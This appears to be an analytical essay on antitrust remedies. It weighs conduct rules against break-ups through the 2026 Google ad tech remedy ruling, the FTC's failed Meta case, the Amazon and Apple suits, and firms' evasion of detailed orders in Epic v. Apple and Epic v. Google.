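- DFP must work with Prebid, and through it with other exchanges, in the same way that it works with AdX.
- AdWords must not favor Google's own products when it bids, although it can still bid differently where that serves an advertiser's goals.
- Google must give publishers data on winning and losing bids.

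The opinion requires the new connections to be "functionally equivalent" to Google's internal ones (Rijo, 2026, *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*). The rules apply worldwide, and a monitor and a technical committee will check compliance.

In a press release, the Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a substantial victory and took credit for Google's concessions, though it had an interest in presenting a defeat on its main request as a success. Google's executives had repeatedly offered new commitments while testifying, and the company made more after the trial, including the rule against favoritism by AdWords. This sequence suggests that the threat of a break-up helped the department get stricter rules than Google had first proposed.

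Brinkema also agreed with the department that ending a monopoly is a proper aim in a monopolization case, which Google had disputed. But she didn't order a sale, because she expected conduct rules to serve that aim.

### Did the government need a buyer?

Brinkema criticized the government for not identifying a buyer for AdX, an omission its lawyers conceded at closing arguments. According to Digiday, she had pointed out during the trial that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review.

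Montoya objects that interested companies did testify, and that they couldn't commit to buying AdX before examining its records. This is a good objection, because companies don't normally promise to buy a business without seeing its accounts, and Google had no reason to share them before it had to. The government's plan would have given Google 90 days to prepare these documents and about a year in total to sign a contract. If courts required a committed buyer before ordering a sale, a defendant could block almost any sale by refusing to cooperate.

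Standard Oil and AT&T didn't need buyers, because they distributed stock in the new companies to their own shareholders. AdX would have been harder to spin off, since it runs on Google's computers and would have to be moved to others. The government wanted a buyer with the technical ability to take it over, which reduced the number of possible buyers. The lack of a buyer was a problem, but a court could have set a deadline for finding one and imposed conduct rules if nobody suitable came forward.

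### Would appeals have delayed a sale too long?

The strongest practical objection to a sale was probably that an appeal could delay it. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* reports that Brinkema said at closing arguments that conduct remedies "could go forward whether there is an appeal pending or not", but that a divestiture would be harder to enforce during an appeal. Courts often pause a sale while a company appeals, because a sale is hard to reverse.

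Without an appeal, the difference in timing between a sale and conduct remedies would have been smaller than it sounds. The government's schedule allowed about 15 months to sell AdX, the same time Brinkema expected the conduct remedies to take. The buyer would have needed until about two and a half years after the judgment to move AdX onto its own systems, and customers would have had up to another year to follow. An appeal could have delayed each of these steps by years.

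But the government had also asked for the connections to Prebid and rival ad servers, and those could have started on time while the appeal continued. Delay makes a sale less valuable, since rules might already have restored competition by the time the sale happened, but it doesn't explain why the court couldn't order both rules and a sale.

The better argument for rules alone is that they might make the sale unnecessary. If publishers can get AdX's bids through any ad server, the tie is gone, whoever owns AdX. According to Montoya, Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts don't use divestiture to remedy illegal tying. This argument makes sense for the tie, since a court can end it by making Google offer the two products separately. But the argument is less convincing for the two monopolies, because Google had also strengthened them with auction rules that would have helped AdX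 even without the tie.

### Was the market changing too fast?

Brinkema doubted that anyone could say what advertising technology would look like in three to five years. She acknowledged that AI had changed that field less than it had changed search, but she thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to break up the business.

Department of Justice lawyers had tried to answer this point with slides quoting the judge's own prediction, in an earlier opinion, that Google's scale and technical sophistication would "further benefit" its open-web display business. If AI favors companies with a lot of data and computing power, it could strengthen Google's position rather than erode it.

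Uncertainty is also a problem for detailed rules. A requirement to connect AdX to Prebid helps only as long as publishers still sell ads through systems like Prebid. Microsoft's protocol rule and IBM's 1956 decree both had this problem. The benefit of a sale depends less on how the auctions work. But a court can revise or drop a rule that has become useless, while it can't easily undo a sale. Rapid change is therefore a reason for caution about any remedy, especially the conditional sale of DFP, which depended on a decision several years away.

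That part of the plan may also have hurt the government's case. One observer quoted in AdExchanger's *How Google Stands In The DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* thought it had made Google's job easier because, while companies sell businesses all the time, no one is familiar with a sale that might happen years later.

### Who would have paid for a separation?

AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* notes that many small publishers use DFP, Google's ad server, for free, and that a sale could have put that at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the ad server for a small website costs $200 a year and the website's ads bring in $500 a year in exchange fees. A company that owns both the ad server and the exchange can give the ad server away and still make $300, while a company that owns only the ad server loses $200 unless it charges for it.

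The example also shows that the free ad server isn't necessarily a good deal. The publisher pays for it indirectly, because the exchange takes its $500 out of what advertisers spend. If a sale increased competition and the exchange fees fell to $250, the publisher could pay $200 for its ad server and still be $50 better off. If the fees fell by less than $200, it would be worse off. Nobody knew which would happen, and publishers that sell few ads through exchanges would have had the least to gain. The government's escrow account could have covered some of the cost of switching, but not a permanent fee.

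Publishers disagreed about a break-up. News publishers had been key witnesses for the government, and some wanted Google to lose the business. Others had dreaded years of disruption, and Digiday found a mixture of relief and resignation after the ruling. Some thought a sale would simply have moved Google's power to a new owner. They had a point, because a vertical break-up leaves each separated business as large as before.

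Google also said that AdX was too tightly integrated with its other systems to separate. Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex and take too much work, according to Montoya. The government's own plan reflected some of this difficulty, since it would have required Google to offer the buyer cloud computing services for at least five years. The new exchange might therefore have depended on Google long after the sale. The conduct remedies aren't simple either, since Google's engineers estimated that building the new connections would take 12 to 15 months.

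### Would Google find new tactics?

The government's best argument for a sale was that Google kept replacing one tactic with another. Publishers used header bidding to get around first look, but AdX then had the last look. When Google dropped last look, it brought in unified pricing rules. A judge could ban all three, but Google could invent a fourth and would still profit from it as the owner of AdX. Matthew Huppert, a lawyer for the Justice Department, predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way", according to The Current's *Google avoids ad tech breakup*.

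Google answered that distrust isn't a legal basis for a break-up. In its post-trial brief, it said it was committed to following the court's order and had added a longer monitoring period, better access for the monitor and measures against circumvention.

According to Montoya, Brinkema gave little weight to Google's history of changing tactics. In her view, courts don't impose structural remedies to provide "certainty" that a company will have no incentive to break the law again. That is reasonable as a statement of law, since almost every monopolist would otherwise face a break-up. But the government's argument didn't depend on certainty. A rule is less useful when the company is likely to get around it, and a court choosing between two remedies should take that likelihood into account.

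The history is still imperfect evidence of what Google will do now, because Google adopted all three practices before any US court had told it to stop, and it would now risk being held in contempt if it violated a court order. Google's behavior under orders from other authorities is more relevant. Montoya says the government presented evidence that Google had violated remedies imposed abroad for the same practices, and that Brinkema played this down too.

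The decision also left Google some freedom. It exempts DV360, and Brinkema rejected almost all of the proposed terms against retaliation. A publisher that depends on Google for its income might hesitate to complain to the monitor, just as concert venues were afraid to complain about Live Nation.

Courts often say that judges should be humble about their ability to manage markets, a familiar reason for avoiding break-ups. In its slides, the Justice Department also argued that this was a reason to order a sale, because conduct rules require a judge to supervise the market for years. The AT&T case supports this argument only in part, since that break-up still needed twelve years of court supervision. The government's plan for AdX also had many rules attached, so it would hardly have freed the court from supervision.

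### The European Commission's view

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, examined the same products but leaned toward a sale. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion. It found that DFP had given AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google Ads had largely steered its demand to AdX, according to Digiday's *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges*. The Commission ordered Google to stop favoring its own products and to present a plan within 60 days for dealing with its conflicts of interest. That November, Google announced a plan that offered changes to its products but no sale.

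The Commission has said that only divesting part of Google's services would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*), but it hadn't ordered a sale by the day of Brinkema's order.

The two authorities broadly agree about what Google did and differ mainly in how much they trust rules. The Commission sees a conflict of interest, because a company that represents both buyers and sellers and also runs the auction will always have a reason to tilt it. Brinkema accepted that the incentive would remain but thought rules and a monitor could contain it. The Commission hasn't yet had to find a buyer or defend a sale in court, so its opinion isn't evidence that a sale would work. If it orders one, it will face most of the obstacles that Brinkema described.

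### The unfinished judgment

Brinkema told the two sides to turn her opinion into a single proposed judgment within 30 days. They filed a 41-page draft on October 2, 2026, but it contained competing versions of many terms in square brackets. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes the main disputes. The government wants AdX open to rivals in six months, and Google wants twelve. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law required it. The two sides also disagree about who gets which data and how much power the monitor should have. Google wants to leave out the government's section on enforcement.

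Another of Google's clauses, which concerns the count that the government lost, would state that the rules for AdWords don't depend on any finding that AdWords has market power. The government left this clause out.

Some of the agreed terms will also need careful monitoring. AdX is only required to answer requests from a "qualified" version of Prebid, which must include code that Google publishes and must not degrade the information passing between the systems. The condition is reasonable because AdX can't work with every modified copy of Prebid, but it also gives Google a say in which copies qualify.

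Rajeev Goel, the chief executive of the rival exchange PubMatic, has warned that a connection alone won't give publishers a real choice, because bids also have to arrive in time and the data has to be usable. Suppose a website waits half a second for bids. If AdX's bids reach DFP in 0.4 seconds but take 0.6 seconds to reach a rival ad server, the rival's customers will get none of them, even though Google has built the connection. PubMatic is suing Google for damages over the same conduct, so it isn't neutral, but a monitor should be able to measure this kind of failure.

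The remedy also has limited time to work. If the six years start when the judgment takes effect and the connections take 15 months to build, publishers will have them for less than five years. After that, Google could in principle withdraw them, whereas a sale of AdX would have been permanent.

Brinkema had not signed the judgment when Rijo described the draft on October 6. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reports that Google has already sought to appeal the liability ruling. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has left open an appeal against the refusal to order a sale. Any appeal from the final judgment would go to the Fourth Circuit. The D.C. Circuit decided the Microsoft case and is hearing the search appeals, but the Fourth Circuit doesn't have to follow that court's causation test,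 so the two courts could adopt different standards for breaking up a company.

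## Can an integrated technology firm be taken apart in practice?

The judges in both Google cases doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the businesses the government wanted sold. A business that was recently a separate company is easier to split off than one that was built inside its owner. Critics of break-ups often compare them to unscrambling eggs, which is too pessimistic for the first kind of business but closer to the truth for the second.

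### What a separation involves

Breaking up a firm first requires deciding which parts to separate. Kwoka and Valletti (2021), in *Unscrambling the eggs*, recommend looking for "fault lines", the boundaries between businesses that used to be separate companies or that still do distinct work. These are easiest to find where a firm bought a business and kept running it separately.

Suppose a court orders the owner of a social network to sell its photo app. The app has its own code but may rely on the parent's software to log users in, block spam and choose ads. The parent can copy that software for the buyer, but the buyer still needs computers to run it and engineers who understand it. Software also tends to mirror the structure of the organization that wrote it, a pattern programmers call Conway's law. If one team wrote code for both products, the code may have no natural dividing line.

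Shared data is easier to divide than a building because both companies can keep a copy. But if the parent keeps everything it learned from the app's users, it also keeps some of the advantage that the sale was meant to remove. If it has to delete the data, its own product may get worse.

Staff are harder to divide because a court can't make them move. It can let the buyer recruit the app's engineers and stop the parent from paying them to stay. Hafiz (2022) points out in *Rethinking Breakups* that debates about break-ups have neglected the effects on workers. Contracts with advertisers and suppliers also need dividing, and some can't pass to a new owner without the other party's consent.

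The list of assets a company must give up in a breakup is long even for a simple product. The FTC once made Magnesium Elektron give up a business that produced magnesium plates for photoengraving. According to Kwoka and Valletti, the order covered intellectual property, product specifications, manufacturing technology, research records, contracts, customer lists and operating manuals.

A divested business usually can't run on its own from the first day, so its former owner agrees to provide services such as computing and payroll for a limited time. Its software may stop working properly if the agreement ends too soon, but a long agreement keeps the business dependent on a company that may want it to fail, as might have happened with Google's ad exchange.

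The parent can sell the app or spin it off. A buyer can bring money and experienced managers, but the companies that know the business best are often competitors, so a sale to one of them may create a new antitrust problem. A spin-off needs no buyer, but the new company must have its own management and finances.

The order also has to stop the parts from recombining. It can bar the parent from buying the app back, but the parent could get much of the same benefit from a long exclusive contract with it. The order may therefore have to restrict such contracts too.

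### The case that break-ups are workable

*In Defense of Breakups* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that skepticism about break-ups rests on outdated anecdotes and leaves antitrust law with no effective answer to monopolies. Van Loo points out that leading companies regularly break themselves up and that business scholars have studied how they do it.

Voluntary break-ups are common. Kwoka and Valletti cite a survey of 86 of the 100 largest US companies, which made 2,307 mergers and acquisitions and 1,611 divestitures in the 1990s, or nearly two divestitures per company per year. They also cite a study by the consulting firm Bain of about 40 large divestitures, which typically took 12 to 18 months and cost an average of 1% of revenue. Many of these companies were reversing an earlier merger, as AOL and Time Warner did in 2009, but Hewlett-Packard split a much more integrated business in 2015.

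Forced separations have worked too. AT&T divided 24,000 buildings and 70 million customer accounts in two years. The FTC has also reversed some completed mergers. In 1998 the Hearst Trust, which controlled an important database of drug information, bought its main competitor, Medi-Span. The FTC sued three years later, citing "extraordinary price increases" and an incomplete merger filing. Hearst had to sell the Medi-Span business to a buyer the FTC approved, and both databases were still operating when Kwoka and Valletti wrote about them.

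Kwoka and Valletti know of no attempted break-up that proved impossible to carry out, and no obvious example of one that harmed competition. Crandall would dispute the second claim, since he thinks separating film studios from theaters may have raised ticket prices. The first claim is more convincing, though courts have mostly chosen to break up firms that were easy to split.

They propose separating the businesses that a dominant firm has added to its core platform. They would not split a social network into several smaller ones, because users want to be where their friends are, and one network would probably take over again.

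Van Loo thinks the government could improve on past break-ups by relying more on the business sector to design and carry them out. AT&T's managers did this work after the company had settled, but a company that is still fighting a break-up order is likely to be much less helpful.

### The case against structural remedies

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago and later a federal judge, argued in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (1981) that courts should abandon structural remedies in every case about exclusionary practices. The article appeared in the magazine *Regulation* about two months before AT&T agreed to its break-up.

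Easterbrook thought that judges could not know how large the new companies should be. A judge would have to estimate the costs of companies that did not yet exist and the demand for their products at different prices. Military officials often misjudged the cost of new weapons by 100% or more, even though they controlled the demand, and he saw no reason to expect judges to do better. Markets reward managers who predict these things well, but judges do not lose pay when a divestiture goes badly wrong.

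A split could also waste good management and weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose a $100 million research project would save a company $1 on each of the 150 million units it sells. The project saves $150 million, so it is worth doing. If a court splits the company into two equal competitors, each would save only $75 million, and neither would pay for the project alone.

The argument that a loss of scale reduces research applies mainly to horizontal break-ups, because a company split vertically can still sell as many units of its own product. Even after a horizontal break-up, the two companies could share the cost of research or license the results, and competition might push them to innovate more. Patenting in telecommunications rose after the AT&T break-up, so a loss of scale doesn't always reduce innovation overall.

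Easterbrook's broadest argument was that big monopolization cases take so long that new competitors usually arrive before the case ends. The only monopolies left for a court to break up are those that have lasted for decades, which he thought were the most likely to owe their position to efficiency. IBM's decline fits this argument well, but exclusionary practices such as Google's default contracts can also help a monopoly last.

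Litigation is also expensive. Easterbrook noted that in a $5 billion case, it can be worth spending $50 million to improve the chance of winning by one percentage point. He preferred fines and specific bans.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein also warned of the dangers of structural remedies under Section 2 in *Monopolization Follies* (2009). But Easterbrook made one exception to his rule, for recent large mergers where a court could re-establish the original companies. He therefore agrees with Kwoka and Valletti about the easiest cases, but disagrees with them about firms that have been integrated for a long time, for which there is much less evidence.

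### How often do divestitures succeed?

The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from mergers. The FTC often lets two companies merge if they sell some of the businesses in which they compete. Two FTC studies, *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999) and *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), examined what happened to the businesses that were sold.

| | 1999 review | 2017 review |
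|---|---|---|
| Sample | 37 divestitures under orders from 1990 to 1994 | Case studies of 50 orders from 2006 to 2012 |
| Meaning of success | The buyer could operate in the market | Competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two to three years |
| Overall success rate | 28 of 37 (76%) | More than 80% of orders |
| Sale of a complete business | 19 of 22 (86%) | All succeeded |
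| Sale of selected assets | 9 of 15 (60%) | About 70% |

The 2017 review covered 89 orders, but it used less detailed methods for 39 of them, which involved industries such as supermarkets and pharmaceuticals. It also had a separate category for remedies that restored competition more slowly.

Both reviews found that buyers did better when they got a complete business. This may partly be because complete businesses were easier to sell, but a buyer of selected assets also has to supply whatever is missing, and it may not discover what that is until after the sale.

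The success rates are encouraging, but the FTC was judging its own work. The 1999 review relied mainly on interviews with buyers, and a buyer can survive without competing hard enough to keep prices down. The 2017 definition of success is better, but measuring competition involves a lot of judgment.

Some divestitures have failed badly. When the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, they divested 146 stores to Haggen, a chain that had owned only 18. Haggen filed for bankruptcy within the year, and Albertsons bought back some of the stores.

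Charles River Associates' *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023) cites the mixed record of merger divestitures as a reason for caution about later break-ups. Moss (2018), who favors stronger enforcement, also accepts in *Realigning Merger Remedies with the Goals of Antitrust* that some structural remedies fail. She argues that the government should block more mergers outright, but blocking a merger is no longer an option once a firm has its monopoly.

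### What changes when the owner resists

Companies that sell a business voluntarily, or to get a merger approved, have good reasons to complete the separation, but a monopolist under a court order may be better off if the new company is weak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the social network's owner can sell either of two packages. The strong one includes the best engineers and sells for $1 billion, but it creates a rival that will cost the owner $400 million in profits. The weak one sells for $800 million and costs the owner only $100 million in profits. The owner nets $600 million from the strong package and $700 million from the weak one, so it prefers to sell the weak one.

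A court can appoint a trustee to run the sale, or order the owner to add more assets if nobody suitable wants the first package. Kwoka and Valletti suggest that the sale include more than the original overlap where necessary, so that the owner bears more of the risk of failure. These measures help, but the owner still knows far more about the business than the trustee does.

A firm can also make itself harder to divide by combining its operations before a court rules. According to Kwoka and Valletti, people suspected General Motors of combining the assembly operations of its five divisions partly to prevent a break-up, and Facebook of integrating Instagram and WhatsApp for similar reasons. The motive is hard to prove because integration can also save money.

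The problem is worse where there were never two companies. Chrome has always been part of Google, so a court couldn't restore an earlier Chrome company. Even an acquired business can stop being separate from its buyer. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and has since mixed its assets with Google's own, and Kwoka and Valletti concede that there may no longer be a distinct DoubleClick to separate. They would instead stop Google from operating at every stage of the advertising market at once. That is still a structural remedy, but it requires dividing the business in a new place.

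A break-up is still possible, but these difficulties mean that the FTC's success rates probably overstate the chance of success when a monopolist resists. There are too few comparable cases to estimate by how much.

### The attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta

The FTC's case against Meta, formerly called Facebook, involved two businesses that had once been independent. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and let them go ahead. In December 2020 it sued, alleging that Facebook had bought the two companies to remove them as threats to its monopoly, and asked the court to separate them from Facebook.

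Instagram was probably fairly easy to separate at first. Kwoka and Valletti quote a former Instagram employee who told a congressional inquiry, "If you can put them together, you can pull them apart." The employee thought Facebook could copy the shared code and undo about a year of changes. But those comments date from 2020, and copying code wouldn't have given Instagram its own data centers or advertising staff.

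Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a trial that lasted more than six weeks. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) decides only that Meta doesn't have a monopoly now. Boasberg therefore didn't need to rule on whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had been anticompetitive, or consider a remedy, including how to separate them from Meta.

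The result depended on which apps counted as competitors. The FTC said Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in "personal social networking", mainly keeping up with friends. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg agreed with Meta, whose share of the time people spent on these apps was around 30%, far too low for a monopoly. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put the share at 54%, which still wasn't enough, since courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65% or 70%.

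Boasberg had good evidence that the apps had become similar. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, many from strangers. Meta had added Reels, a short-video feature, to Instagram in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In a Meta test, users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than users without it. Boasberg also considered what people did when one of the apps became unavailable, for example after India banned TikTok.

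The FTC replied that this kind of evidence can mislead, an objection called the *Cellophane* fallacy after a 1956 Supreme Court case. A monopolist raises its price until some customers start to leave. At that price, even a poor substitute can look like a close competitor, although it wouldn't have kept the price at a competitive level. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the FTC argued that Meta had raised the "price" by showing more ads and letting quality fall. Boasberg wasn't persuaded, because he found that the apps had improved and that users barely minded the ads. In one experiment, people who saw no ads on Facebook spent only 7% more time there.

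The ruling is fairly convincing about competition in 2025, but Boasberg left open whether Meta had a monopoly in earlier years. TikTok only arrived in the United States in 2018, six years after Facebook bought Instagram. An independent Instagram might have given users a better alternative in the meantime, or it might have failed without Facebook's money.

The FTC announced on January 20, 2026, that it would appeal the ruling in Meta's favor, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Its spokesperson said that Meta's market power had been "on full display" in 2020. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Meta stressed that little of what users now see comes from friends, MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported in August. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Meta (Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's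 Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). The FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Even if the FTC wins the appeal, it will probably be far from a break-up. It would still have to prove that the acquisitions were anticompetitive and then persuade a judge to undo them.

### Why late cases are harder to win

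A market can change while the case is in court. Boasberg's opinions of 2021 and 2022 on whether the case could proceed didn't mention TikTok. He later held that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, because the law that lets it seek these injunctions applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC argued that it should also be able to act if an old violation was still harming competition. Boasberg thought this might be a sensible law, but not the one Congress had passed.

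This gives a company a reason to delay. If it buys a rival and enjoys ten years of weaker competition, it may escape a break-up because another firm has since entered the market. But a break-up may do much less good once that firm is competing, and it would still be disruptive. The rule is more reasonable as a limit on break-ups than as a way to deter bad acquisitions.

As time passes, it also becomes harder to show what the acquisition changed, and therefore harder to meet the causation test from the Microsoft case. Instagram's growth after 2012 could have come from Meta's investment, Instagram's own potential, or the spread of smartphones.

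The government's case for a breakup also looks weaker if it approved the merger earlier. Patel notes in *Merger Breakups* (2020) that the antitrust agencies had reviewed and cleared nearly all the technology mergers that critics wanted to undo. Approval doesn't make a merger permanently legal, and the agencies can learn from what happens afterward. But a judge may wonder why the government now sees a threat it didn't see at the time, and the company has spent years investing in the business it was allowed to buy.

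Late challenges are rare. Kwoka and Valletti cite a database of 47 US enforcement actions against completed mergers since 2006, of which only three came more than three years after the merger. Even a successful challenge doesn't guarantee a separation. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital group near Chicago, bought a nearby hospital in 2000, and later studies estimated that its prices to insurers rose by about 24%. In 2007 the FTC ruled against the merger, but decided that too much time had passed to undo it safely. Instead, it told the group to set up separate teams to negotiate with insurers. Kwoka and Valletti doubt that two teams working for the same owner would compete.

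Suing earlier isn't a complete solution, because the government then has to rely more on predictions. In 2012 nobody could have known how large Instagram would become. Kwoka and Valletti suggest requiring companies to report data for some years after a merger, so the agencies can spot problems while the businesses are still easy to separate.

Following the Meta ruling, Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) advises technology companies under investigation to consider gathering evidence that past market shares don't predict future competition.

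### Amazon and Apple

The government's suits against Amazon and Apple were still pending in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. Neither case is mainly about acquisitions, so a court that wanted to break up either company couldn't simply reverse a merger.

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, and that it effectively makes sellers use its delivery service to qualify their products for Prime, its membership program. The complaint asks the court to stop these practices and leaves room for structural relief, but it doesn't name a business for Amazon to sell. As of late 2025, a trial on liability only was scheduled for February 2027.

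A structural remedy could separate Amazon's warehouses and delivery from its online store. Kwoka and Valletti list logistics among the parts of Amazon that might be separable. But Amazon built much of that network itself, and customers value having the store and delivery work together. A court might find it easier to stop Amazon from favoring sellers who use its delivery service.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024. They allege that Apple protects a smartphone monopoly by restricting products that would make it easier to switch to another phone, such as cloud gaming apps, digital wallets and rival smartwatches. They want the court to end these restrictions and order whatever else is needed to restore competition, but they haven't named a business for Apple to sell. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and it had no trial date by late that year.

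## How do firms respond to detailed rules?

Firms often follow the wording of a detailed rule in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, when a court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment systems, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission that cancelled most of the savings. Regulators can't foresee every such response, but they can correct one fairly quickly if the rule is easy to check.

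### Why detailed rules invite formal compliance

The firm knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does. It knows what each change would cost and how customers are likely to react, so it can pick the form of compliance that helps its rivals least. It can also change a fee or redesign a screen in weeks, while a court or agency may need a year or more to gather evidence and issue a new order.

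Firms can also profit from delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns $40 million a month from a fee that a regulator wants to end. The firm replaces it with a similar fee, and the regulator takes 15 months to strike that down. The firm collects $600 million in that time, so even after a $500 million fine it is $100 million better off than if it had complied at once. Delay doesn't require bad faith. Microsoft's protocol documentation was years late, although the judge found no willful and systematic violation.

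A firm can undermine a detailed rule by exploiting a loophole, adopting a replacement practice or disobeying the rule. Suppose a court orders an app store to let apps link to lower prices elsewhere. If the order doesn't mention fees, the store could exploit this loophole, or gap in the text, by charging a fee on every purchase made through the links. The store could instead allow the links for free and pay the most popular apps not to use them. This is a replacement practice, a different act with much the same effect, like Google's successive auction tactics. Or the store could disobey the order by continuing to reject apps that contain links.

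A penalty may be enough to stop a firm from disobeying a rule, but closing a loophole requires rewording the rule, and stopping the firm from replacing a banned practice with another requires a broader ban. The two sides in a case often disagree about whether the firm has used a loophole or disobeyed the rule.

### Epic v. Apple: a right to link, at a price

In 2020, Epic Games added its own payment option to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite to avoid Apple's commission. Apple removed the game from its App Store, and Epic sued. Apple won most of the case. But in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by stopping apps from telling users about other ways to pay. She ordered Apple to let apps include buttons and links to outside payment systems.

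The order took effect in January 2024, after the first round of appeals. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of roughly 12% to 27% on the resulting purchases, according to InternetUA's *Apple знову програла Epic Games* (2026). It also restricted the design and placement of the links and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app.

On a $10 purchase, the developer kept $7 after Apple's standard 30% commission. If the customer used a link instead, Apple took $2.70, and the developer also had to pay a payment company. If that company charged 50 cents, the developer kept $6.80. The developer would lose more if some customers saw the warning and gave up on the purchase.

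Epic went back to court, and in April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for willfully violating her order. She concluded from internal documents that Apple had knowingly chosen the most anticompetitive option at each step. She barred Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases in the United States and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges.

A right to use links is worth little if using them costs more than not using them. Apple could reasonably say that the 2021 order didn't mention commissions, but the documents made it hard to believe that Apple had simply misread the order. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but did not rule out a reasonable commission.

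That left the trial court to decide what "reasonable" means. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15%, after a Supreme Court pause in the dispute expired within about a day (Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). At 15%, the developer in the example would keep $8, so links would finally save it money. But the judge now has to set a price, the same problem courts face with compulsory licenses, and a price is much harder to enforce than a ban on any commission was.

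The Supreme Court agreed in June to review the contempt rulings (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026). It then refused to let Apple put off defending its rates in the lower court (MacDailyNews, *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown*, 2026). Epic filed its main brief on November 13, and the Court will hear the case on January 11, 2027. Linked purchases in the United States remain free of commission until then, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

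More than five years after the 2021 order, nobody yet knows what Apple may charge for a link. The Court's decision could also affect firms outside the app store business. If the Court limits contempt to violations of an order's express words, other firms under decrees will have more reason to look for gaps. If it upholds the contempt finding, they will also have to consider an order's purpose.

### Epic v. Google: a faster correction

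Epic also sued Google, and in December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to Google Play's full catalog of apps. The order also restricts practices Google might turn to instead, such as paying developers to launch their apps only on Google Play.

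In late 2025, Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would have avoided the biggest changes in Judge Donato's order. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it came alongside an $800 million business partnership. According to a passage reproduced in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026), Nancy Rose, an economist who advised the court, doubted that the settlement would help rival stores overcome Google Play's advantage soon enough. The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, so the original order applied.

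Google opened its app store to rival app stores on July 22. By then, Google and Epic were already arguing over whether Google had to show them in ordinary search results or could put them on a separate page (Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search*). At a hearing on August 13, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got results for physical shops such as Walmart, but none for rival app stores. Users who found one had to press a "View" button before they could install it, an extra step that ordinary apps didn't require.

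Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that Donato gave Google a week to fix these problems and told it to make the search work for every variation of a request that was "even only 70 percent properly phrased". Stanciuc considers this unusually testable for a court order. Nobody has defined what makes a phrase 70% correct, but either side can type in a search and show the judge the result.

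The correction came about three weeks after Google opened its store, compared with 15 months in Apple's case. One reason is that the evidence was public, whereas Gonzalez Rogers had relied heavily on Apple's internal documents. Donato had also asked for monthly reports on the three-year order, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. Even so, the first rival store arrived in Google Play more than two and a half years after the verdict.

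The rival stores may also struggle to get popular apps. Google includes developers' apps in them by default, but developers can opt out, and the technology writer John Gruber guesses that the big developers will. If they do so freely, Google isn't evading the remedy, though the remedy will achieve less.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission, which enforces it, has designated seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper has broken competition law before the duties apply. These took effect for the first gatekeepers in March 2024. Among other things, a gatekeeper must:

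- let users remove most pre-installed apps and choose their own browser and search engine;
- allow apps and app stores from outside its own store;
- let businesses tell customers about offers elsewhere, free of charge;
- make certain features of its operating system or messaging service work with rivals' products;
- get users' consent before combining their personal data across services;
- avoid favoring its own products in rankings.

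The maximum fine is normally 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

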